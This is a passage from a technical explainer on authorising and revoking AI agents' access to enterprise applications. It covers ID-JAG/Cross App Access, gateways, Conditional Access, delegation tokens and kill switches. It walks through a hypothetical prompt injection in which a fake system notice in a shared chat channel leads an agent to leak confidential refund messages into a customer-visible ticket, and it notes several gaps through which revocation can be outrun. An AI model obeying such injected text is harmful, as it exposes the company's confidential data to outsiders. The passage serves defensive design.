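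These protections depend on the vendor's programmers. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the documentation for the protocol's Python software kit, explains that the kit authenticates the client but leaves the vendor's code to validate the ID-JAG. It warns vendors to take the permissions from the ID-JAG and never from the agent's request, since a client can put anything in a request. A chat vendor that took them from the request could give an agent a token for posting messages when the identity provider had approved the agent only for reading them.

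Developers also have to decide how the agent learns which authorization server to use. In an example by Parecki and colleagues, the agent gets this information from the application. The Python kit instead requires the developer to set the server's address in advance. Otherwise, a compromised MCP server could direct the agent to an attacker's address, and the agent would send its secret and the grant there.

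An ID-JAG has to identify a user. Acme's agent reads chat on behalf of an employee, so that connection can use one. In the ticket tool, the agent acts under its own identity, so it has no employee's assertion to exchange for an ID-JAG.

The grant may not identify the agent precisely, either. The client claim identifies an application, and Parecki and colleagues warn that identifying the application doesn't replace identifying the actor. If one application runs three agents, the chat vendor may see the same client for all three. The ID-JAG can include an *act* field, but the May draft leaves future extensions to define how a provider should verify an agent's identity and record it there.

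### The application's vendor still issues the access token

Parecki and colleagues chose to have the chat vendor, rather than the identity provider, issue the access tokens that the chat service accepts. The vendor's authorization server decides whether to honor an ID-JAG, which of its scopes to grant and what token to issue.

Suppose Acme's identity provider approves two scopes, one for reading new messages and one for searching old ones. The chat vendor might grant only the first because Acme's subscription doesn't include search for agents, or refuse both because it has suspended the employee's account. A vendor that advertises support for ID-JAGs doesn't promise to accept any particular company's grants.

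This arrangement makes sense because the chat vendor knows which accounts it has suspended and what each customer has paid for, and the identity provider usually doesn't. But it means that Acme's provider can block a connection but can't guarantee one, and it doesn't decide how long the access token lasts.

The veto also applies only to connections that use XAA. If the chat vendor still offers the ordinary consent screen, an employee can use it to connect an agent that Acme's policy would refuse. In the example by Parecki and colleagues, an agent falls back on that screen when a vendor doesn't support ID-JAGs. Anthropic lets administrators require a Claude connector to connect only through the identity provider, which prevents this bypass in Claude. For other agents, the chat vendor has to prevent it. An MCP server can signal that it requires the managed route, and the Model Context Protocol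 instructs client developers not to send the user to a consent screen in that case. Acme should therefore ask the chat vendor whether it supports XAA and whether an administrator can turn off ordinary consent.

Acme has fuller control over applications it builds itself. Okta's *Secure an Amazon Bedrock AgentCore agent* describes the same two exchanges for a custom agent, but both take place at authorization servers that Okta hosts for the customer. Acme would then set the policy for both exchanges and would not need an outside vendor to honor its grant.

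### Why the agent has to come back

In ordinary OAuth, the agent renews its access with a refresh token from the chat vendor. Parecki and colleagues advise vendors not to issue one in exchange for an ID-JAG. When the access token expires, the agent then has to present an ID-JAG again. The last one has probably expired too, so the agent requests a new one from the identity provider, which applies its policy again. If Acme has disabled the employee's account in the meantime, the provider will refuse. A refresh token would let the vendor make that decision instead, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation.

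If the agent still holds a refresh token from the identity provider, it can request a new ID-JAG without the employee signing in again, so it can keep working overnight. Each time, the provider checks that nobody has revoked the refresh token and should look up the employee's current details. The agent will have to stop only if the policy requires a fresh sign-in, which the employee must complete in a browser.

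The chat vendor sets the access token's lifetime, which determines how often the agent returns to the identity provider. In one example by Parecki and colleagues, an ID-JAG that is valid for five minutes is exchanged for an access token that is valid for 24 hours, so the agent would contact the identity provider about once a day. In the Python kit's example, the access token lasts five minutes. Anthropic argues that short lifetimes are practical for companies under this scheme because employees don't notice the renewals. That seems right, but Acme cannot impose a short lifetime on a vendor that offers only a long one.

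Published guidance differs on whether an agent may use the same ID-JAG twice. Parecki and colleagues allow it until the ID-JAG expires. The authorization server in the Python kit's example rejects a second use, and according to the kit's documentation, developers should not store the ID-JAG. Okta tells developers to keep the ID-JAG in memory until it expires, which avoids a new exchange on every request. If the ID-JAG lasts five minutes, the difference hardly matters for security, but an agent that follows Okta's advice could fail at a vendor that accepts each ID-JAG only once.

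### Who supports it

MCP has its own version of Cross App Access, called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, in which an AI application uses an ID-JAG to get a token for an MCP server. The maintainers declared it stable on 18 June 2026. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. The first clients were Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Seven vendors had servers that accepted it: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase.

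Five days later, Okta (2026) named 26 early adopters of Cross App Access. Five make products that request access (Claude, Cursor, Docker, Visual Studio Code and Zoom), and twelve make applications that hold data. Zoom is in both groups. The other ten make gateways, identity software and tools for developers. Okta's customers could not connect the supported applications through its catalogue of ready-made integrations until August.

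On 24 August, Okta (2026) announced that it had added Cross App Access to its core sign-in product at no extra charge. More than 20,000 customers use that product and could turn the feature on, though not all of them have necessarily done so. The catalogue listed 14 integrations at the time. By Okta's June categories, one of them (Claude) requests access, two are gateways, and eleven hold data. The eleven include Notion, which was not on the June list.

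According to WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to developers, Claude's general release added Datadog, Notion and Slack to the original seven, with Exa, Miro and Zoom coming next.

The number of identity providers to choose from has grown more slowly. In September 2026, Tabata and Obuchi described ID-JAG support in Keycloak, an open-source identity provider that companies can run themselves. Descope's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* documents the protocol for the vendor's customers, covering both their own agents and outside agents that connect to their applications.

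Support for Microsoft Entra as the identity provider is uncertain. The MCP maintainers count Microsoft among the adopters, but the only Microsoft product they name is Visual Studio Code, a client. Atlassian's ticket *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)* records requests from customers who use Entra. As of late August 2026, Atlassian had not tested Entra with its MCP server or assigned anyone to the request, and its setup instructions covered only Okta. According to the ticket, the protocol is not inherently specific to Okta, so Entra may need little more than testing and documentation.

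Google does not appear on the MCP maintainers' launch list or on either of Okta's. Okta has little reason to advertise a competitor, although it did include Keycloak. A company that signs its employees in through Google should assume it needs another route until Google and the application's vendor both confirm support.

Entra customers already have a more direct method for MCP servers they run themselves. *Secure a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server with Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), Entra Diff's copy of Microsoft's documentation, describes an agent that uses its own Entra identity to get a token for the server and sends the token with each call. The server has to accept Entra tokens, and Acme can configure its own server to do so but not a chat vendor's.

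### Three implementations for one connection

A connection through Cross App Access requires three parties to write software. The identity provider has to issue ID-JAGs, the agent has to request and present them, and the application's authorization server has to accept them. The resource server doesn't have to change, because it still receives access tokens from the same authorization server. If any of the three doesn't support ID-JAGs, Acme's connection has to use another route.

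Partial adoption therefore covers fewer connections than it may seem to. If Acme's identity provider, half of its agents and half of its applications support the protocol, at most a quarter of the possible pairings of agent and application are covered. If Acme instead uses four agent products, one of which is Claude, and a hundred applications, including all eleven from Okta's August catalogue, the catalogue covers 11 of 400 pairings, or just under 3%. A few pairings could still carry most of the traffic if most of Acme's work with agents happens in Slack and Atlassian's products.

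Each pairing also needs some administration, because the agent must be registered with every application's authorization server. Parecki and colleagues describe a way to reduce this work. The agent uses a web address as its identifier and publishes its details there for any server to look up. The Python kit doesn't allow this for ID-JAGs and requires someone to register each client in advance.

Connecting Acme's ticket agent would also cost more than connecting Claude. Okta's free feature covers agents that already support Cross App Access, but a custom agent requires a subscription to Okta for AI Agents, a separate product, according to Okta's developer guide. That subscription also covers things the protocol does not, such as service accounts and stored secrets.

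Some agents will need ordinary user consent even if every vendor adopts the protocol. Parecki and colleagues recommend it only for confidential clients, meaning applications that can keep a credential secret. A program distributed to thousands of laptops can't keep a shared secret, because anyone with a copy can extract it. For these programs, they recommend the usual consent screen.

### Gateways, vaults and consent for everything else

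InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* calls the June launch a meaningful but partial step, and says organisations without a supporting identity provider will need a fallback. Acme has three main choices for a connection that Cross App Access does not cover.

| Route | What has to change | Where the identity provider can refuse | How an agent can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
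| Gateway | The agent sends its requests to the gateway | When the agent needs a token for the gateway | By contacting the application directly with its own key |
| Token vault | The agent fetches its credentials from the vault | When the agent next needs a credential, if the vault checks with the provider | By keeping a copy of an earlier credential |
| Per-user consent | Nothing, if the application already supports OAuth | When the employee signs in to approve the agent | By renewing its token with the application's vendor |

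A gateway is a server that sits between agents and applications and forwards requests. Suppose Acme's personnel system accepts only an API key. Acme stores the key in the gateway and configures the gateway to accept tokens from Acme's identity provider. To get a personnel record, an agent obtains a token for the gateway and sends its request there. The gateway checks the token, adds the API key and passes the request on. The personnel system's vendor doesn't have to change anything, and the agent never receives the key. Aquera, one of the adopters on Okta's June list, sells MCP servers that connect agents to personnel, finance and customer-record systems.

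Gateways can also help when the agent doesn't support ID-JAGs. The Agentic AI Foundation publishes a sample configuration for a program called agentgateway. The administrator enters the application's authorization server, the address of its data and a single scope for reading to-do items, and the gateway uses an ID-JAG to get access. Developers then don't have to build the exchange into every agent.

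Because the gateway handles every request, it can also block individual actions. Enterprise-Managed Authorization cannot do this because, as InfoQ explains, it has no visibility into traffic after the application's authorization server issues a token.

The gateway holds credentials for many applications, so a break-in would expose all of them, and if it stops working, every agent behind it loses its connections. If it uses one key for all agents, the personnel system's log will show every request under the same account, and Acme will need the gateway's log to tell the agents apart. The gateway protects only the traffic that goes through it, so Acme has to remove old keys from its agents and, where it can, block the agents from contacting the application directly.

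A token vault is easier to add than a gateway, because the agent still calls the application directly and only the source of its credentials changes. But the gateway is safer for a permanent API key.

Per-user consent remains reasonable for applications with little sensitive data. It takes no work to set up, and the employee at least knows she has connected an agent. But Acme has to find and revoke these grants at each vendor separately.

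For Acme's own agent, the chat connection can move to Cross App Access if the chat vendor and the identity provider both support it. The ticket tool is harder to move because the agent files tickets under its own identity and an ID-JAG needs a user. Acme could have the agent file each ticket on behalf of a support employee, or it could put a new API key in a gateway. Either way, someone still has to delete the developer's old key.

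## Limiting what each agent may do

Once Acme's agent can connect to the chat service, Acme has to decide how much of the service the agent may use. Suppose the employee who set up the agent can read 400 channels. Acme's administrators are willing to let the agent read 30 of them, where customers and support staff discuss the product. Today the agent's task is to file tickets for faults in the latest release, and all the reports of those faults are in one channel.

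### From the whole application to a single request

Each row of this table describes a narrower permission than the row above it.

| Level | What the permission covers | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The chat service | Anything the employee can do there, including reading 400 channels, posting and deleting |
| Scope | Reading messages | Read 400 channels |
| Records | Reading messages in listed channels | Read 30 channels, or one if Acme lists only that channel |
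| Action | One request for today's messages in the release channel | Read those messages once |

The chat vendor decides which scopes exist. If it offers only one scope for reading messages, Acme's identity provider can approve or refuse that scope but can't limit it to 30 channels.

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023, lets an agent request access to particular records. The agent sends a structured description of the type of data, the actions and the items it wants. Acme's agent would request permission to read messages in 30 channels, giving the identifier of each. The authorization server approves all or part of the list and passes the result to the resource server, either inside the token or in reply to a lookup. The resource server then has to check every request against the approved list. The extension standardises the format but leaves each vendor to define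 its data types, so Acme can use it only if the chat vendor has defined a type for channels and built the check.

In on-behalf-of access, the agent should reach only the channels that are both on its list and open to the employee. If 30 channels qualify and she leaves five of them at noon, the agent should be able to read only the other 25 from then on. A chat service that compares the list with her access only when it issues the token would let the agent read all 30 until the token expires.

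A restriction in the policy can also be missing from the token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential properly and would still deliver the summary to anyone. The paper's test is that the credentials and checks must allow only effects that the policy permits. Acme would fail the test if its policy listed 30 channels and the agent's token carried only the scope for reading messages, because the agent could also read the other 370 channels.

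How much access a task needs also depends on how the agent does it. Acme's agent could search all 30 channels for the word "fault", or it could read the release channel, where support staff already forward fault reports. A tool that calculates the minimum permissions for the search would correctly return all 30 channels. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* therefore recommends comparing plans before granting permissions. If *A(π)* is the access that plan *π* requires and *G* is the access the agent already has, the agent should look for an adequate plan with *A(π) ⊆ G* and request more access only if there is none. The agent often can't compare plans without exploring first, so the paper suggests authorising limited exploration. Acme could let the agent list channel names and then request the channel it needs, although a name such as "layoffs-march" can itself be sensitive.

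### Conditional Access for agents

Conditional Access is Microsoft's name for the rules that Entra checks before it issues a token. Each rule specifies whom it applies to, which resources it protects, the conditions that trigger it and what Entra then does. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, Entra evaluates the rules on every request for an access token. That usually happens when the previous token expires, or earlier if a security event triggers Continuous Access Evaluation.

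The choice of rule depends on whose name is on the token.

| How the agent gets access | Whom the rule targets | What the rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of an employee | The employee or her group | Block, or require more from her, such as a second proof of identity |
| Under its own identity | The agent identity or its blueprint | Block |
| Through an agent's user account | The agents' user accounts | Block, or require a managed device or an approved network |

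In the first row, the agent works for an employee and the token is in her name, so a rule written for the agent doesn't apply. If Acme blocks her from a resource to stop the agent, she loses access too. Acme can instead stop her from signing in to the agent's application. It can also restrict access by network location, but that depends on where she signs in, not where the agent runs. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced controls for agents on employees' machines that restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps her own access.

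Administrators can easily miss agents' user accounts, because a rule for all users leaves them out, and so does a rule for all agent identities. Microsoft's instructions conflict on whether a rule can apply to only some of these accounts. *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* describes a preview feature for selecting them individually or in groups by label, while the Microsoft overview describes only a rule that covers them all. Acme should test the preview feature before relying on it.

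#### What happens without a rule

If Acme writes no rule for agents, Entra allows every token request from an agent identity or an agent's user account, according to Microsoft's security recommendations for AI. One sentence in Microsoft's overview suggests instead that Entra blocks an agent from any resource the rule doesn't cover. The recommendations are almost certainly right, because an example rule in the same overview blocks agents labelled "Confidential" and lets all others through. Without a rule, Conditional Access won't stop an agent from getting a token, though the agent still needs permissions in the application.

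Relying on labels, as that example does, is risky because the rule doesn't block a new agent that someone forgets to label. A safer rule blocks all agent identities from all resources and makes exceptions for approved ones. An unlabelled agent then doesn't work on its first day, which is inconvenient, but its owner will soon ask why. Microsoft gives instructions for this rule and recommends starting in report-only mode, in which Entra logs what the rule would have blocked.

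#### What changed during 2026

In January 2026, *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026) listed blocking as the only grant control available for both agent identities and agents' user accounts. Farooque, who works at Microsoft, explained that an agent can't answer a prompt for a second proof of identity and doesn't supply the device and session signals that rules for people rely on.

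Blocking is still the only option for agent identities. For agents' user accounts, Microsoft has since added a preview option to require a compliant device, which helps with agents that operate a managed cloud desktop. An agent that runs directly in the cloud has no device to check, so this requirement would block it permanently unless the administrator limits the rule to agents on managed machines.

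*Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026), an independent tutorial from November, reports that Conditional Access for agents is no longer labelled a preview. The feature requires a Microsoft 365 E7 subscription, or Agent 365 combined with a standard Entra or Microsoft 365 licence.

Agent risk scores were still in preview. They are the only condition that a rule for agent identities can use. Entra rates each agent's risk as low, medium or high, using signals such as these from Microsoft:

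- the agent contacts a resource outside its usual pattern
- its sign-ins suddenly increase
- it repeatedly fails to get access, as an attacker trying out stolen credentials might
- the employee it acts for is herself at risk
- an administrator confirms that someone has compromised it

Entra can rate an agent high-risk and still issue tokens to it unless a rule acts on the score. In October, Microsoft (2026) demonstrated a template with two rules for high-risk agents, one for agent identities and one for agents' user accounts, so administrators don't have to remember that they need both. The following month, Microsoft (2026) extended its just-in-time access feature to agents, also in preview, so an agent can hold a powerful role only for the length of a task instead of permanently.

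These rules control which resources an agent can get a token for. They can't limit an agent to 30 of 400 channels, and they don't apply when an agent uses an API key, as Acme's agent does in the ticket tool. Okta's policy check before issuing an ID-JAG is a little finer because it also covers scopes.

### When a permitted agent does the wrong thing

Suppose Acme has set everything up as it intended, and the agent can read its 30 channels and create tickets. Acme shares one of those channels with a customer. Someone at the customer posts a fault report there and adds a line, made to look like a system notice, telling the agent to include in every ticket the last 50 messages from the channel where support staff discuss refunds. The agent treats this line as an instruction. It reads the refunds channel, which is also among the 30, and pastes the messages into a ticket the customer can see.

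This attack is a prompt injection. It succeeds without a stolen credential or a fault in any vendor's access checks. The agent's identity is genuine, its token is valid, and both actions are within its permissions. Acme's identity provider approved the token minutes earlier and doesn't receive the later requests. Even if it did, they would show only an approved agent reading an approved channel.

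Narrower permissions limit the damage. With a token for the whole application, the attacker could have reached any of the employee's 400 channels and made the agent post in her name. An agent with access to only one channel could not have opened the refunds channel. But no permission at this level would stop an outsider from inventing faults and having the agent file tickets about them, since filing tickets is the agent's job.

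Risk scores would probably miss the attack too, because the signals Microsoft lists concern sign-ins and unfamiliar resources, whereas this agent made another request to a service it uses all day.

MCP servers can add to the exposure because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, an agent that authenticates to one can use every tool on it without a separate check for each. If Acme's server had offered a tool for deleting projects as well as the one for creating tickets, the attacker could have used the same injected line to request a deletion.

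Acme needs outsiders' fault reports, so it can't solve this by having the agent ignore what they write. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes between information that helps an agent choose within its permissions and information that would extend them. The agent may use a company directory to work out which Alice the user meant. But following an instruction in a retrieved document to copy Bob in as well would require a new permission, which only someone with the authority to grant it should be able to approve. Limiting a source to answering "yes" or "no" doesn't remove the need for that authority, because if the question is whether a confidential draft may leave the company, a "yes" is enough to release it.

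### Deciding at each tool call

The argument for checking each tool call is that misuse occurs after the identity provider has finished its work. A check on the call can examine details such as which channel the agent is trying to read and who will be able to see the ticket.

Researchers have built many systems of this kind, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* surveys several. Progent checks each call and its arguments against a policy, and requires approval before the policy can be expanded. ToolFence also checks where sensitive values came from. Other systems keep a history of what the agent has done. Acme would need that history to stop the agent from putting text from an internal channel into a ticket that customers can see, because whether to allow the write depends on what the agent read earlier.

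Acme could put the check in a gateway or leave it to each application. The agent's traffic to both the chat service and the ticket tool passes through the gateway, so the gateway can apply a rule that covers the two together. But it has to infer what each call will do, and it may be wrong. If the ticket tool starts emailing a copy of each ticket to an outside address, the agent's call looks the same as before. The ticket tool has information about who can see a ticket, but not about which channel the text came from. The gateway is the better place for Acme's refunds rule. The 30-channel limit belongs in the chat service, where an agent can't avoid it by bypassing the gateway.

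Some limits need a shared record. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two others, each with a limit of one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. The remedy is to reserve the item before buying it, in a single step that only one agent can complete. Retries can also exceed the limit. A purchase that times out may still have gone through, in which case a second attempt buys another item unless the shop can recognise it as a repeat.

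Those who put identity first reply that none of these checks work without it. A gateway can apply a rule about the fault-reporting agent and this employee only if it has reliable proof of which agent is calling and for whom. If Acme's agents share one API key, the gateway can't tell them apart, and the key has to allow everything that any of them needs. This is a good argument for giving each agent its own identity, but it doesn't weaken the case for checking each call, because the refunds attack succeeds no matter how strong the proof of the agent's identity is.

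The harder objection to per-call checks is that someone at Acme has to write the rules and update them whenever a tool changes. Strict rules will also stop the agent from doing legitimate work, and administrators who get enough complaints tend to loosen them.

### Delegation between agents

Acme's fault-reporting agent might have a second agent write tickets, and that agent might send foreign-language reports to a third for translation. At each handover, the receiving agent can use token exchange to get a token with narrower permissions. The authorization server can record the earlier agents in that token but doesn't have to. If it leaves them out, the token that reaches the last service names the employee and the translation agent, but not the fault-reporting agent that started the job.

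On-behalf-of tokens can name both the user and the agent, so *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) overgeneralizes when it says that token exchange produces a new token with no record of the original chain. Otsuka and colleagues point out that even when the server keeps those names, no production-ready standard lets every service along the chain verify the chain back to the person who started it. Services also lack a common vocabulary for scopes, so a program can't mechanically check that "edit issues" in one tool is narrower than "write content" in another.

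#### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorization server before each handover. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone. The issuer uses a secret key *k* and an identifier to compute a signature *s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)*, where HMAC is a function that nobody can run backwards. To limit the token to the release channel, the agent computes *s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "release channel only")* and passes on the identifier, the restriction and *s₁*, but not *s₀*. The second agent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove the first one without *s₀*. The service that receives the token knows *k*, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the token's signature.

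Every service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key, and any service with the key can also forge tokens. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol avoids this problem with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the signer can make. The first block of its token sets out the original permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block naming the next agent, its narrower permissions and the reason for the handover. When Acme's ticket tool receives the token, it can verify who authorised the work and what each agent passed on.

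Prakash tested the protocol's speed and its resistance to attack. In ten runs with two agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, creating, extending and checking tokens took 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds that a run lasted on average, or less than 0.1%. Each handover added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. The delay is too small to be much of an argument against checking a delegation token at every call, though a company's own policy checks could take longer.

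For the security test, Prakash tried six kinds of attack a hundred times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, including the use of forged and expired tokens, but they didn't stop agents from delegating more often than allowed or delegating without giving a reason. These results are less impressive than they sound, because Prakash designed both the protocol and the attacks, and the two kinds that ordinary tokens missed break rules that ordinary tokens don't have. Repeating the same check a hundred times also adds little information. The test does show that the software enforces its own rules, which is useful to know about a new protocol.

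None of the six attacks resembled the one on the refunds channel. Prakash says the token cannot prevent harmful use of permitted tools. The spending limit also applies to each token separately, and nothing in the token tracks the running total. Two agents with 50-cent limits can therefore spend a dollar together, just as the two buyers could each buy an item. The protocol also relies on tokens that last less than an hour instead of on revocation.

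### Asking a person first

For some actions, Acme may want a person to decide. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which lets an agent request approval when nobody is at a browser, works like this if the agent needs a channel outside its 30:

1. The agent contacts the identity provider directly, names the employee and the access it wants, and can attach a short message for her.
2. The identity provider gives the agent a reference number and sends a prompt to the phone she registered earlier.
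3. She approves or refuses on the phone. Meanwhile, the agent checks back with the reference number or waits for a notification.
4. If she approves, the identity provider issues a token.

The chat service might reject that token if its vendor runs a separate authorization server. The token may also permit more than the employee intended. She may have agreed to let the agent read one channel once, but if the token carries the general scope for reading messages, the agent can read anything that scope covers until the token expires.

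A stricter design ties the approval to one exact action. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose this for payments in *Provable Authority*. They are executives at ChainIT, which develops a platform for it. Their system computes a digest, a short code derived from the payer, the payee, the amount and other details, and the person approves it. If anyone changes the destination account afterwards, the digest no longer matches and the payment fails. The agent's credential works only once, for that payment. The design suits a bank transfer better than a fault report, where the ticket's text may change several times before the agent files it.

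Neither design helps much if people approve everything. Suppose Acme's agent files 60 tickets a day, each requiring one read and one write, and asks an employee to approve both. She gets 120 prompts a day. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, she will see a harmful one about every eight working days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones, and is unlikely to read it carefully.

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests letting one approval cover related actions for as long as its conditions hold, and prompting again only for requests that would extend the agent's permissions. Janus, one of the systems it surveys, applies the user's standing rules first and prompts her only about calls those rules don't approve. But a standing approval also covers whatever a misled agent does within its scope. If the employee approves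 "file tickets from the shared channel" for the whole day, an outsider who posts there can exploit that approval for the rest of the day.

Acme's agent should be able to read the release channel and create internal tickets without prompting the employee for approval, but it should need approval to read a channel outside the 30 or make a ticket visible to a customer. The prompt for the ticket should show the text that the customer will see, since the employee couldn't have learned about the refunds from "Allow the agent to update a ticket?"

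When an agent works under its own identity, there is no signed-in user to ask for approval. The sponsor is the natural choice, but Conditional Access can only block such an agent, not hold its request until someone approves it. Acme would have to build that step into the agent's software or the gateway and decide what happens when the sponsor is asleep, though a fault report can usually wait until morning.

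## Cutting off an agent's access

If an attack like the one on the refunds channel gets past every limit, someone at Acme has to stop the agent. Identity vendors sell kill switches that stop an agent from getting new tokens, but the tokens it already holds may keep working.

The time from the agent's first harmful action to its loss of access depends on four quantities:

- *D*, detection: how long a person or a monitoring program takes to notice
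- *C*, decision: how long people take to agree that the agent must stop
- *S*, spread: how long the revocation takes to reach the application and take effect there
- *L*, remaining life: how long the agent's tokens would work if no revocation arrived

The signal spreads while the token runs down, and whichever finishes first ends the access:

*delay = D + C + min(S, L)*

If the application's vendor can't receive revocations, *S* is infinite and the agent keeps its access until its tokens expire.

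Suppose Acme's agent starts pasting refund messages into customers' tickets at 9:00. An alert goes off at 9:20, and by 9:35 the administrator has checked with the agent's sponsor and disabled the agent. Its chat token is valid for another 55 minutes and the chat vendor doesn't accept signals, so the agent can read messages until 10:30. If the vendor had acted on a signal within a minute, the agent would have lost access at 9:36. Faster signals or shorter tokens couldn't have stopped the agent before 9:35, because Acme needed 35 minutes to notice the problem and decide to disable the agent.

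### Okta's kill switch

Okta advertises "an instant kill switch" for agents. When it announced the feature in March 2026, Okta said it could instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens if the agent strayed from its task. But according to an Okta support page from June, an administrator has to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the associated authorization server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too.

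Disabling the authorization server may stop more than one agent. Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of vendor announcements, records that in October Okta began letting customers put several MCP servers behind one authorization server. If Acme did this and then disabled the authorization server to stop its ticket agent, every other agent that gets tokens there would fail at its next renewal.

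Policy violations and odd behavior don't trigger the switch. Okta tells customers on its support page that, for a fast response, they should set up alerts in the system that collects their security logs and keep a written procedure for staff. It also promised automatic triggers in a later release.

There is no sign that Okta has released them. Its help pages in early December 2026 still gave only manual steps for deactivating an agent, and Releasebot's entries for September to November include no automatic trigger. *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Okta is acquiring Permiso Security to improve its threat detection. For now, an Okta customer whose agent misbehaves overnight has to wake someone to deactivate it, and the time that takes should be counted in *D* and *C*.

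Deactivation leaves the agent's owners, credentials and sign-on settings unchanged, according to Okta's help pages. This makes it easy to restore an agent after a false alarm. But if an attacker has stolen the agent's credential, Acme should replace it before reactivating the agent, or the stolen copy may start to work again. Deleting an agent's record from Okta doesn't delete the agent from the platform where it was built.

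#### Cutting an agent off at the gateway

Okta (2026) has a better way to cut off agents that connect through its Agent Gateway, which it opened to early customers in July. If an administrator deactivates one of these agents, the gateway blocks its requests, even those that carry unexpired tokens. A reactivated agent has to authenticate again. The application's vendor doesn't have to support anything new, because the blocked requests never reach the application.

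This is a new position for an identity provider. In an interview that Anthony reports, Ric Smith, Okta's president of products and technology, said the company "had not been inline" for the most part, meaning its products didn't handle the requests themselves. Because the gateway holds the applications' credentials, Acme could also cut off one agent without changing a key that other agents use.

In 2027, Okta plans to have the gateway also judge proposed actions by the agent's context and permitted tools. That might stop some harmful actions before anyone uses a kill switch. But Okta is still researching how to make those permissions narrow without blocking legitimate work, and an agent with an old API key can bypass the gateway.

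Agents may also have a second identity provider. On 19 November 2026, Okta added support for agents whose identities stay with another provider, such as Ping, Descope or Oracle. FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026) gives the example of a company that buys another and wants the acquired company's agents to use its applications. The article describes the kill switch as stopping new access to resources that Okta protects. The agent's original provider could presumably still issue it tokens for everything else, so the buyer would need to cut the agent off at both providers.

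### One agent or every agent in Entra

Microsoft Entra administrators can disable a single agent identity or blueprint, or use Conditional Access to block agents throughout the tenant. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* compares the two methods.

| | Disabling an identity or blueprint | Conditional Access block |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The chosen agent or blueprint | Every agent of a given type, including agents created later |
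| Minimum role | Agent ID Administrator | Conditional Access Administrator |
| Change to the agent's record | Entra marks it as disabled | None |
| When to use it | Acme knows which agent is at fault | Acme doesn't yet know how many agents are involved |

Because agents authenticate with their blueprint's credential, disabling a blueprint should stop all the agents made from it. This would be the natural response if someone stole that credential. If only one of Acme's three fault-reporting agents has gone wrong, disabling that agent's identity leaves the other two running.

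Blocking all agents across a tenant takes three rules. The first blocks agent identities, the second blocks agents' user accounts, and the third stops employees from signing in to agents, which prevents agents from acting on their behalf. If Acme created only the first rule, an agent that reads SharePoint files for an employee could still get tokens in her name.

Microsoft recommends trying the rules in report-only mode first, but there is no time for that during an attack. Acme should create the three rules in advance, study what they would have blocked, and leave them in report-only mode until an emergency. It should also confirm that it has the right licence, because Microsoft's instructions list Entra ID P1, while Bertram's tutorial listed more expensive subscriptions for Conditional Access for agents.

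Even with all three rules on, agents that run under ordinary service principals can continue, because Entra treats them like any other program. The block may even increase the number of such agents. Microsoft warns that some of its own products might fail when they can't use an agent identity, or might fall back to a standard service principal without the tracking and controls meant for agents. After a block, Acme should check its sign-in logs for newly active programs.

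Both methods stop Entra from issuing new tokens. A token it has already issued remains valid until it expires, by default about an hour after issue, unless the application is told to reject it.

### How an application learns to reject a valid token

Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, a September 2026 article on the security firm ERNW's blog, explains that Entra supports neither OAuth's standard token lookup nor its standard revocation request. Microsoft thinks looking up a token on every call would use too many resources. It also tried making tokens expire sooner, but found that this made applications less reliable "without eliminating risks".

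Microsoft's alternative, Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), is a way to tell applications to reject a token before it expires. Suppose one of Acme's agents reads product manuals in SharePoint on behalf of an employee.

1. The agent asks Entra for a token and declares that it can handle an early rejection.
2. Entra issues a token that may last up to 28 hours. A claim in the token marks it as covered by CAE.
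3. An administrator revokes the employee's sessions, and Entra sends this event to SharePoint.
4. The agent presents its token. SharePoint validates the token and also checks whether it has received an event about the employee.
5. SharePoint refuses the request and returns a claims challenge, a message telling the agent's software to discard its stored token and get another.
6. The agent goes back to Entra, which applies its rules again and requires the employee to sign in.

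For users, the events include deleting or disabling an account, changing a password, revoking all of a user's refresh tokens and detecting a high risk. None corresponds to disabling an employee's agent, so to revoke the agent's SharePoint token early, Acme would apparently have to end the employee's own sessions too.

Removing the employee from the group that is allowed to use the manuals may not cut off the agent's access immediately. Microsoft warns that changes to groups and Conditional Access policies can take up to a day to reach services such as SharePoint and Exchange, although it has cut the delay to two hours for some policy changes. For an immediate effect, the administrator has to revoke the employee's sessions.

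### What ERNW measured

ERNW tested how many Microsoft services support CAE. It used five Microsoft client programs to request access tokens for every known Microsoft resource, declaring each time that the client could handle a token being rejected before it expired. It received tokens for 780 resources, but the tokens for 40 of them were encrypted and could not be inspected. Of the remaining 740 resources, 33 (about 4.5%) had tokens with the claim that marks CAE support.

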